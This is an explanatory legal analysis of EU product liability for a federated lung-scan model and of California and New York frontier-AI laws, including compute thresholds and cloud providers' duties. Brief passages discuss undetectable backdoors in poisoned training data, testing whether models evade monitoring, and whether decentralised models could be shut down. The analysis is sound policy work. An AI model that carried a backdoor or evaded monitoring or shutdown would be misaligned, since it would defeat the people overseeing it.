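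If the firm lawfully sells even one copy of the stroke model before August 2028, it can generally keep selling the same design without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes that design. However, providers of high-risk systems intended for use by hospitals and other public authorities must comply by August 2030, even if the design hasn't changed.

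## The EU Product Liability Directive: who pays when a jointly trained model causes harm

A company that breaches the AI Act may be fined, but the fine doesn't go to the people its product has injured. They can seek compensation under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive. It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, and a 1985 directive still covers older ones. As first published, the new Directive applied only to products placed on the market after 9 December, so neither directive covered products placed on the market on that day. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the date in May.

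Suppose three hospitals, in Spain, Germany and Canada, use federated learning to train a model that finds tumours on lung scans. A Dutch university coordinates the project and combines the hospitals' model updates on computers rented from a cloud company. An American firm builds the model into a product and sells it in Europe from March 2027 through an Irish importer. The Spanish hospital had labelled many small tumours as harmless scars, so the model often misses such tumours. It misses one in a patient in Munich, and so does her doctor. By the time another doctor finds the tumour, it has spread, and her losses come to €300,000. German law will normally govern her product liability claim, because she lives in Germany and the firm sells the product there.

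### What the patient has to prove

Software counts as a product under Article 4, whether customers install it or use it over the internet, and a recital lists AI systems as an example. Liability does not depend on fault, so the firm may have to pay even if it was careful. But under Article 10 the patient must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it.

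Article 6 of the Directive covers personal injury and damage to property or data, except property the victim used only for work and data they used even partly for work. The Directive does not cover discrimination, breaches of privacy (which data protection law covers separately) or purely financial losses, and companies cannot claim compensation under it.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. No test finds every tumour, so a single miss proves little, but the patient's case is much stronger if the model regularly misses one kind of tumour. A warning in the manual would not make such a product safe. Courts can treat a product as defective because it belongs to the same series as one already proved defective. Every copy of a software version is identical, so one successful claim should help other patients.

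To see how the patient might prove causation, suppose experts agree that a safe product would find 90 of 100 small tumours and that this one finds 55. If the safe product would find all of those 55 and 35 more, the defect accounts for 35 of the 45 misses, or 78%. A safe product would therefore probably have found her tumour. She also needs medical evidence that earlier treatment would have helped.

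She can prove the defect by showing that the finished product was unsafe, even if nobody can tell which hospital supplied the wrong labels. This removes much of the difficulty that secure aggregation and hidden training data would otherwise create for a claim against the seller.

### Who counts as a manufacturer

The Directive makes certain parties in the supply chain liable. The table shows where each party in the example probably stands.

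| Party | Likely position | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| American firm | Liable as manufacturer | A successful defence, such as proof that nobody could have discovered the defect |
| Irish importer | Liable alongside the firm | It would not be liable if the firm were based in the EU |
| Dutch university | Liable as maker of a defective component | Releasing the model as non-commercial open-source software |
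| Spanish hospital | Probably not liable | Supplying a separate trained module commercially |
| German and Canadian hospitals | Not liable | A defect in something they supplied as a component |
| Cloud company | Not liable for renting out the training computers | Hosting the finished product, if a fault in the hosting caused the harm |

A manufacturer is anyone who develops a product, has somebody else design or make it, or puts their name on it. The definition clearly covers the firm. It also covers providers under the AI Act, so the same company will often answer to both the regulator and the patient.

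Because the firm is outside the EU, Article 8 also makes the importer liable, along with any representative the firm has appointed in the EU. Other EU rules require foreign makers of medical devices to appoint a representative, so the patient should have somebody to sue in Europe even if the firm sells downloads directly from the United States. A distributor is liable only if the patient cannot identify a responsible party in the EU and the distributor does not name one, or its own supplier, within a month.

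The university probably counts as the manufacturer of a component, because it produced the model, which is software that the firm built into its product. Article 8 makes a component's manufacturer liable if the component made the product defective and the product's manufacturer had integrated it or agreed to its integration. The university can avoid liability if it proves that the defect came from the design of the firm's product or from the firm's instructions. This defence might succeed if the firm had told the university to reduce false alarms by ignoring small marks, but not if wrong labels were the only cause. The university would also have difficulty arguing that it was only doing research if it had licensed the model to the firm for a fee.

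### Is a dataset a component?

The Spanish hospital made the original mistake, but its liability is much less certain. Article 4 defines a component as any tangible or intangible item, raw material or related service (a type of digital service) that is built into a product or connected with it. Training data might qualify, because it is intangible and engineers often call it a model's raw material.

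The hospital could reply that labelled scans are information. According to the recitals, information is not a product, and product liability rules should not apply to the content of digital files. The EU's Court of Justice took a similar view of the old directive in 2021, when it held that harmful health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. A label that calls a tumour a scar is a false statement, as that advice was.

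This does not completely settle the matter. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), the German bill to implement the Directive, explains that a component's maker can be liable even if the component is not itself a product. Its main example of such a component is a digital service.

The hospital's better argument is that its scans never became part of the product. The model learned from them, but they stayed in Spain, and the product works without them. A court would therefore probably not treat the dataset as a component. Data that a product needs during use is different. For example, the Directive classes live traffic data for a navigation system as a related service.

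### Updates and trained modules

In federated learning, the hospital sends updates to the university. (The Directive uses "updates" to mean new versions of software for users, which do count as components.) A federated update fits the definition of a component better than the hospital's scans do, because it is an intangible item that the university deliberately combines with the model. No court has decided whether it is a component, but one might see it as a contribution to the manufacturing process instead, because it no longer exists separately once the university has averaged it with the others.

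Even if the update is a component, a hospital that never supplied anything in the course of a commercial activity is not liable. A hospital that took part only for research has a reasonable argument that it meets this condition. The argument is weaker if the hospital receives a share of the sales. Public ownership alone is not a defence, because products made for a publicly funded service can still count as commercial.

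The patient would also have to show that this hospital's update was defective and made the product defective. That brings back the tracing problem, especially if the university used secure aggregation.

A trained module, like those in FlexOlmo, is much easier to classify because it is a separate piece of software. An investigator can also trace a fault in it to its owner. An owner that supplies a defective module commercially could therefore have to pay the patient's entire loss. This gives data holders who fear claims an unfortunate incentive to prefer averaged and masked updates, which are harder to trace. A coordinator that wants traceable modules may have to offer their owners insurance or promise to reimburse them.

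### Does renting out computers create liability?

The Directive does not apply to services as such, except for related services, which are digital services that a product needs to perform one of its functions. The cloud computing used for training is not a related service, because the finished product runs without it. The cloud company is therefore not liable under the Directive for the hospital's wrong labels, even though the training ran on its machines.

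If the company also hosts the finished product, the product stops working whenever the hosting service fails. The company could then be liable as the provider of a defective related service, for example if the service mixed up two patients' scans. It would still not be liable for a tumour that the model missed while the service worked correctly.

The anonymous peers that trained Covenant-72B are in a more difficult position than the cloud company, because they supplied updates as well as computers and earned tokens for it. If updates are components, the peers might be liable for a defective one, although an injured person would have trouble identifying them.

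### Retraining after the sale

Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by proving that a defect probably arose after they placed the product on the market. Article 11 removes this defence for software that is still within their control. If the hospitals keep training the model and the firm sends its customers a worse version in 2028, the firm is liable for that version too.

If the Munich hospital retrains the model on its own scans without the firm's agreement, it could be treated as the manufacturer. This happens if the change is substantial, for example because it creates a new risk the firm had not planned for, and the hospital then puts the modified product into service. The hospital can escape liability by proving that the harm came from a part it had not affected. This defence is reasonable for a refurbished machine but difficult to use for a neural network, because ordinary retraining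 can change nearly all the parameters.

### Evidence held by a hospital that nobody has sued

The firm knows far more about its product than the patient does. Under Article 9, once she has presented enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must order the firm to disclose the relevant evidence it has. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The firm may have to prepare new documents, such as a table of its test results by tumour size.

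Article 10 then contains several presumptions that help the patient. The firm can try to disprove each of them.

| What has happened | What the court presumes | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence | Defect | The firm withholds its test results |
| The product broke a safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | Defect | The firm skipped a compulsory medical test |
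| The product obviously malfunctioned in normal use | Defect | Unlikely, because a missed tumour is not an obvious malfunction |
| The product is defective and the harm is typical of the defect | Causation | The model misses small tumours, and a late diagnosis follows |
| Proof is excessively difficult even after disclosure, but a defect or a causal link is likely | Defect, causation or both | The patient cannot explain how the model reached its answer |

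The patient must give arguments that proof is excessively difficult, but she does not need to prove the difficulty. The recitals mention machine learning as a technology that can cause it.

Suppose she sues only the firm. The scans and labelling records are in Spain, so the firm cannot disclose them, and the court should not presume a defect merely because they are missing. The Directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law. A German court can order third parties to produce documents in some circumstances, and it can ask a Spanish court for help under EU rules on taking evidence, but both routes take time.

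Evidence might also be at the firm's disposal if the firm has a contractual right to demand it. The German bill leaves room for this reading because it refers to evidence within the defendant's power of control. A firm is still better off with such a right, even if it may then have to disclose more evidence. If its own tests show that a defect is likely, the court can presume one, and the firm may need the hospital's records to disprove it, so lacking them would hurt the firm more than the patient.

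She could also sue the Spanish hospital, and Article 9 would then apply to it. But she would first need enough evidence to make a claim against it plausible, and most of that evidence is in the hospital's own files.

### Dividing €300,000

If several parties are liable for the same damage, Article 12 makes them jointly and severally liable. For example, the patient can claim the full €300,000 from the Irish importer, which would then have to recover the money from the others. No contract between the parties can reduce her claim, and national law cannot cap it.

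Her doctor's mistake does not reduce the compensation either. Under Article 13, a manufacturer owes the injured person the full amount even if someone else's act or omission contributed to the damage. The same rule would apply if an outsider had deliberately poisoned the training data. Only the patient's own fault, or that of someone she is responsible for, can reduce the amount.

Article 14 lets a party that has paid seek a contribution from the other liable parties under national law. Under the German bill, each party's share depends mainly on how far it caused the damage. Suppose a court assigns 50% to the firm, which never tested the model on small tumours, 20% to the university and 30% to the Spanish hospital. The importer has recovered its payment from the firm, so the table omits it.

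| Situation | Firm | University | Spanish hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three are liable | €150,000 | €60,000 | €90,000 |
| The hospital is not liable, and no contract makes it contribute | About €214,000 | About €86,000 | €0 |
| All three are liable, but a small company replaces the university and the firm has waived recourse against it | €210,000 | €0 (the small company) | €90,000 |

As the middle row shows, the dispute over components matters to the firm because it needs a contract to recover the hospital's share if the hospital's contribution is not a component. The firm may have a contract only with the university, which would then have to claim from the hospital under the consortium agreement. A limit on liability in either contract would leave the firm or the university with part of the loss.

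The last row reflects a special rule for small software makers. Under EU definitions, a small enterprise has fewer than 50 employees and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million, usually counting related companies. If such an enterprise supplies a software component, the product's manufacturer can agree in the contract not to seek recourse against it. This agreement does not bind the patient, who can still sue the small company for the full amount.

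A claimant has three years to sue from when she knew or should have known about the damage, the defect and who was liable. Her right generally expires ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear.

### Open-source models

The Directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If the university had published the model on these terms and the firm had built it into a paid product, the firm would be liable for defects in the model but the university would not. According to the recitals, contributing to such software does not count as making it available on the market, which would help protect the hospitals too.

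A non-commercial release therefore leaves the seller with most of the risk. This is fair if the seller can test the model and decide not to use it, but the seller may have nobody to recover its losses from.

The exclusion does not cover openly licensed software if the developer charges for it, or requires personal data and uses that data for anything beyond improving the software's security or compatibility. A company that gives away a model to promote a paid service might also be acting commercially. Covenant AI released its model for free, but it could face this question because it is a company.

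### Defects that nobody could have discovered

The development-risk defence protects a manufacturer that proves the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, not what the manufacturer knew. The defence would probably fail in the tumour case, because a specialist could have found the wrong labels by reading the scans, and a test on small tumours would have exposed the weakness. The firm had agreed not to see the scans, but that agreement has no bearing on the state of scientific knowledge.

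A backdoor would be a harder case because Hughes and colleagues found no method that reliably exposed every backdoor, so a manufacturer could argue that the one in its product was undiscoverable. The patient could reply that inspecting the data before training might have revealed the poisoning. Courts will have to decide whether a defect counts as undiscoverable when known methods could have revealed it but the project's privacy rules prevented anyone from using them. The wording of the defence suggests that such a defect does not count, because the defence refers to the limits of knowledge, not limits the parties chose.

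### National laws in December 2026

All 27 member states must write the Directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and many were late. In late summer, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and twelve with draft laws. Another seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no publicly known progress.

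Germany has since joined the first group. Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung* that the German parliament passed the law on 8 October and the official gazette published it on 27 October. By 4 December, Austria had published only a ministry draft, and no government bill was before parliament. CMS's *Transposition Time* notes that Northern Ireland, although outside the EU, also has to implement the Directive.

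These delays could matter to patients because a directive does not normally create duties between private parties until a state has put it into national law. If the patient lived in Spain and Spain missed the deadline, a Spanish court would have to interpret existing Spanish law in line with the Directive as far as possible. She might also have a claim against the Spanish state for any loss the delay caused her.

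Member states generally cannot make the rules stricter or weaker, but some differences remain:

- **Development risks:** Finland excludes the defence, and Hungary limits it for medicines. Germany keeps it, except for products of genetic engineering.
- **Difficult proof:** Reed Smith reports that the Finnish and Swedish proposals use less demanding language than "excessive difficulties". This might help patients, but it may conflict with the Directive.
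- **Disclosure:** Some states are writing special rules, while others rely on their existing procedures. Belgium's government acknowledges that the Directive goes further than its present law.
- **Distributors:** Denmark wants to keep a rule under which a distributor must prove that it did not make the product dangerous.
- **Pain and suffering:** National law decides whether victims receive compensation for this and how much.

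### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

National law still governs fault-based claims. In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier. A court could have presumed that a defendant's breach of a relevant duty of care caused an AI system's output if the claimant had shown that the breach occurred and had probably influenced the output. Courts could also have ordered providers and users of high-risk systems to disclose evidence. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and it did so later that year.

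National law therefore governs most claims against data holders and compute providers, as well as losses that the Product Liability Directive leaves out. For example, if three companies jointly trained a recruitment model that unfairly rejected an applicant, the applicant would have to rely on discrimination law or another national rule. A company that lost money because of a faulty model would usually rely on its contract.

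In Germany, the patient could still sue the Spanish hospital under the Civil Code's general rules on fault. She would have to show that the hospital owed a duty of care to people it had never treated, that it labelled the scans carelessly, and that those labels caused her injury. The withdrawn directive might have helped her establish the link between the labels and the model's answer. It would not have given her the hospital's records, because its disclosure rules did not cover organisations that only supplied training data.

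## California's SB 1047 and SB 53: dangerous capabilities and the duties of compute providers

A company that only rents out computers for training has few duties under the EU's AI and product liability laws. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required such companies to find out who was training very large models on their machines and to be able to stop them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. A year later he signed SB 53, which puts duties only on developers.

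Both bills concern disasters that could result from a model's dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help somebody make a biological weapon or attack a power grid. They would therefore not help a patient whose tumour a model had missed.

### What SB 1047 would have required

The bill (AGORA, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, 2024) applies to "covered models", whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. It defines critical harms as mass casualties, damage of at least $500 million from certain cyberattacks or crimes, and other harms of similar gravity.

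Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, write a safety protocol and be able to shut the training down promptly. The developer would then have had to test the model, and could not have released it if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. An independent auditor would have checked the developer's compliance every year.

The bill defined a computing cluster as machines joined by fast data-centre links that could together perform at least 10²⁰ operations per second. That is roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, working at the precision common in training. At full speed, such a cluster would complete 10²⁶ operations in a million seconds, or less than twelve days. When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the cluster's operator would have had to:

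- record the customer's identity, business purpose and means of payment
- assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model
- keep the network addresses and times of the customer's access
- keep records of these checks for seven years and show them to the state's Attorney General on request
- be able to shut down promptly any machines the customer was using to train or run models.

A developer whose violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety could have faced a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the training computation, or 30% for a repeat violation. If that computation cost $100 million, the maximum would have been $10 million, or $30 million for a repeat violation. An operator's first violation would have cost at most $50,000, a trivial amount for a company renting out $100 million of computing time. Related violations could have cost the operator up to $10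 million in total.

### What SB 53 kept

A California State Assembly analysis described SB 53 as "much narrower than its predecessor". The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025).

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but drops the cost condition. It also counts computation the developer later uses for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Every developer of such a "frontier model" must publish basic facts about it on release, including its intended uses. The developer must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

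Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, and must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It doesn't require an audit or prohibit the release of a dangerous model.

Cluster operators have no duties under SB 53. Members of the public can report incidents, so an engineer at a cloud company could do so voluntarily.

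### Who is the developer when nobody trains alone?

SB 1047 defined a developer as "a person that performs the initial training of a covered model" or does a large amount of fine-tuning. A "person" could be a joint venture, an association or any "group of persons acting in concert". Ten companies that trained a model together could therefore have been one developer, even without forming a legal entity. The bill did not settle which of them would have had to write the safety protocol, or whether a hospital that only supplied data was acting in concert with the rest.

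SB 53 defines a frontier developer as "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". Its definitions do not explain "person" or mention groups. The words "initiated the training" fit a coordinator well, even one that owns no computers. But the definition also refers to the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use". It is unclear whether this covers only a company's own machines or also those its partners contribute. Including the partners' machines is the more natural reading for a coordinator that directs the whole run, but less obviously right for equal partners.

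| Joint run above 10²⁶ operations | Developer under SB 1047 | Developer under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| One company directs the run on other people's computers | The company | The company |
| Several organisations make the decisions together | Probably the group | Unclear; perhaps each organisation that started the run |
| Volunteers' machines follow a protocol that nobody manages | Possibly everyone who knowingly cooperates | Perhaps whoever launched the run, if anyone can identify them |

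The revenue test creates another gap. A developer's revenue includes that of its affiliates, but only companies under common control are affiliates, so a consortium of independent smaller companies could train a frontier model without having to publish a plan for catastrophic risks.

The timing of the duties also suits a single developer better. Sharing a model with outsiders mainly so that they can help develop it does not count as deployment, so a coordinator can send the model to participants in every round before publishing anything. This is sensible when the participants are hospitals bound by a contract, but in an open run like Covenant-72B, where every peer held a complete copy, the model would already have left the coordinator's control by the time the report was due.

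### Should cloud companies identify their customers?

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed similar federal duties. American cloud companies would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers and report any that trained a large model capable of helping with malicious cyber activity.

Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, a critical essay written soon after the SB 1047 veto, predicted that the proposal would "almost certainly become public policy". In January 2025 President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order behind the rules on reporting AI training. The identity checks could have gone ahead because they also rested on an order from his first term, but no final rule appears to have followed.

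The case for such duties is that very large training runs are hard to hide from the company that hosts them. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* explains that cloud companies already collect data on how much computing and network traffic their customers use. They could also give the government information about customers who rent from several providers. A cloud company can cut off a run even if the developer won't cooperate, and before anyone has released the model.

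The main objection, raised in Hyperdimensional, is that a cloud company cannot know a model's potential capabilities before training, when even the developer might not know them. This is a strong objection to the federal reporting rule, which depended on capabilities, but a weaker one to SB 1047, whose checks began with the amount of computing, which an operator can measure. The operator would still have had to assess what the customer intended, largely from the customer's own answers.

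Confidentiality is another concern. A cloud company that opened a hospital's files to look for dangerous material could break its contract and data protection law, and sealed hardware might prevent it from looking. SB 1047 did not require such searches, because an operator can check a customer's identity and switch off machines without reading files. Even so, a record of who is training large models, and when, is commercially sensitive, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft all rent computers to AI companies that compete with them.

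In a joint training run, these checks would usually identify whoever rented the machines. They would not identify the data holders or reveal poisoned data, so they would work much better against dangerous capabilities than against backdoors.

### Is 10²⁶ operations a good test of danger?

Regulators like compute thresholds because a developer can estimate the computation before training begins, and nobody has to inspect the data. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the definition every year, starting by January 2027. The department must consider whether developers can know in advance that the law covers them and whether outsiders can verify that it does.

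Computation is an imperfect basis for regulation because it measures what went into a model rather than what the model can do. Newsom similarly warned in his veto message that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as those the bill covered.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) provides strong evidence for this objection. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning. These models therefore seem to fall below SB 53's threshold, even though the law counts reinforcement learning.

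Anthropic could still count as a frontier developer if even one of its models passed the threshold, and a commenter in that discussion thread thinks its strongest models probably did. But SB 53 requires transparency and incident reports only for frontier models, so the company would not have to report an accident with a smaller one. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish gave a real example, an incident involving Hugging Face that fell outside the rules because of the threshold.

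Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for large developers, the same level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. McCandlish thinks this would affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because he believes its training is more efficient. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, opposes the lower threshold. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that it is about a hundredth of the computation used to train leading models and would burden smaller developers. Anthropic's disclosure a few days later weakened this comparison, because some frontier models had used far less computation than he suggested. A revenue test like SB 53's can exempt small companies, but it would also exempt many consortia.

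Any fixed threshold will miss increasingly capable models as training becomes more efficient. Hyperdimensional notes that 18 months after GPT-4's release, models with only 8 billion parameters matched it on important benchmarks.

SB 1047's cost condition would have made this worse. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, or 1.44 × 10¹⁸ per hour. A run of 10²⁶ operations then takes

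$$\frac{10^{26}}{1.44 \times 10^{18}} \approx 69 \text{ million chip-hours}$$

The bill would have covered the model at $2 per chip-hour, when the training run costs about $139 million, but not at $1.40, when it costs about $97 million.

Other simple measures have similar problems. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed limits based partly on a model's loss in pretraining. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Kaplan prefers both to test what finished models can do, whether they can evade monitoring and how much they contribute to developing new AI, and to place outside evaluators inside the companies.

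Tests like these require someone who has the whole model and is willing to examine it, which in a joint run is usually the coordinator. The amount of computing is therefore more useful for deciding who must test a model than for deciding whether it is dangerous. A coordinator can work out before training that it will have to run the tests, and set aside money and staff for them.

### Could anyone shut down a decentralised model?

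Splitting a training run among several sites weakens reporting rules based on size, but experts disagree about how much this matters.

The researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told Transformer that only about a dozen companies own enough computing power to train a frontier model, even across several locations. A government could track their chip purchases, and would probably notice anyone else who built large data centres and connected them with fibre-optic cable. Ege Erdil of the research group Epoch AI thought that training a frontier model on ordinary computers over the internet was almost impossible.

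When Transformer published this, the largest model it could cite as an example of low-communication training had 10 billion parameters. Covenant-72B is much larger, but its training used only about 0.5% of the computation in the Californian threshold, so the calmer view is still reasonable for now. But that view depends on frontier models needing enormous amounts of computation, and Anthropic's disclosure suggests that they need less than many people assumed. Transformer also warns that monitoring could become harder if reinforcement learning, which needs less communication, makes up more of the training.

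Kryś and colleagues are more concerned about how to stop a model after training. Anyone can download an open model, but running it for many users still takes expensive machines, mostly in large data centres where a government can intervene. If a network of volunteers trained and ran its own model, governments would lose that means of control. They cite Folding@home, a volunteer project for simulating proteins, which had about 280,000 graphics processors at its peak. The comparison is only a rough guide to what volunteers could assemble, since simulating proteins is very different from training a model.

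SB 1047 would have done little about such a network. Its shutdown duty for developers covered only models under their control, and its duty for operators applied only to enormous clusters. A government would have to find the people running the machines, possibly in dozens of countries.

Governments should not necessarily try to prevent decentralised training. Kryś and colleagues expect the largest companies to stay ahead, because they can adopt the same techniques and have far more chips. If decentralised models remain well behind and defences against misuse improve, intervention may be unnecessary. These models could also reduce the power of a few companies and be trained on private data that its owners won't share. Hyperdimensional argues that strict controls could lead developers to work in secret.

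A network would be easiest to change before anyone had a reason to shut it down. Designers who want to avoid a central operator could at least agree in advance on how participants would stop a run and test the procedure while the model is still small.

### New York and federal pre-emption

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows California's model. It uses the same thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). The state opened a registration website for large developers on 10 November 2026. A week later, the Attorney General announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

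The fine amounts below for SB 53 and the RAISE Act come from BillTrack50, a website that tracks legislation, and Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Vetoed in September 2024 | In force since January 2026 | In force from January 2027 |
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations |
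| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours |
| Duties of compute providers | Identify large customers and be able to shut down their machines | None | None |
| Largest fine for a developer | 10% of the computing cost, then 30% | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

An Illinois law takes effect in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, counts the New York and Illinois laws as descendants of SB 53 and regards this kind of law as a way to gather evidence while the risks are uncertain. That is a fair defence of a modest law, but SB 53 will produce little evidence about cloud companies or data holders, since neither has to report anything.

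Congress could override these laws through pre-emption, the principle that valid federal law prevails over conflicting state law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal them. As of early December 2026, Congress did not appear to have passed a law overriding them.

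Anthropic was among those seeking a federal law. Its head of federal affairs said it had given draft text to a few congressional offices, in a statement that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Somebody leaked the draft in October. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that safety advocates thought the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop.

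### How US negligence law would divide the loss

SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not compensate victims, who would mostly have to rely on each state's ordinary law. In a negligence claim, the injured person has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused the harm. A jury can divide the fault among several parties by percentage.

The amount the victim can collect from any one of them varies by state. Suppose a jury in the lung-scan case finds the firm 50% at fault, the university 20% and the Spanish hospital 30%. It awards the patient $200,000 for medical costs and lost earnings and $100,000 for pain and suffering, but only the university can pay.

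| State's rule | Costs and earnings | Pain and suffering | Total from the university |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full joint and several liability | $200,000 | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| California's mixed rule | $200,000 | $20,000 | $220,000 |
| Each party pays only its own share | $40,000 | $20,000 | $60,000 |

Secure aggregation could make it impossible to prove which hospital caused the harm. In *Summers v. Tice*, a Californian case from 1948, two hunters had carelessly fired towards a third, who could not prove whose shot had hit him. The court required each hunter to prove that the shot was not his. A patient could argue for the same rule if all three hospitals had labelled their scans carelessly. The argument would probably fail if only one had been careless, because the rule would then make innocent hospitals pay.

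A cloud company would be hard to sue successfully, because American courts do not usually require a business to control what its customers do unless it has a special relationship with them or with the victim. SB 1047 might have changed this in California, where a court can presume negligence if the defendant broke a law meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. Without such a law, the claimant would probably need evidence that the company knew what its customer was doing.

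That evidence is easier to get under US procedure than under the EU's product liability rules. A claimant in the US can demand documents from organisations she has not sued, so she could ask an American cloud company for its logs. She would normally need a Spanish court's help to get the labelling records in Spain.
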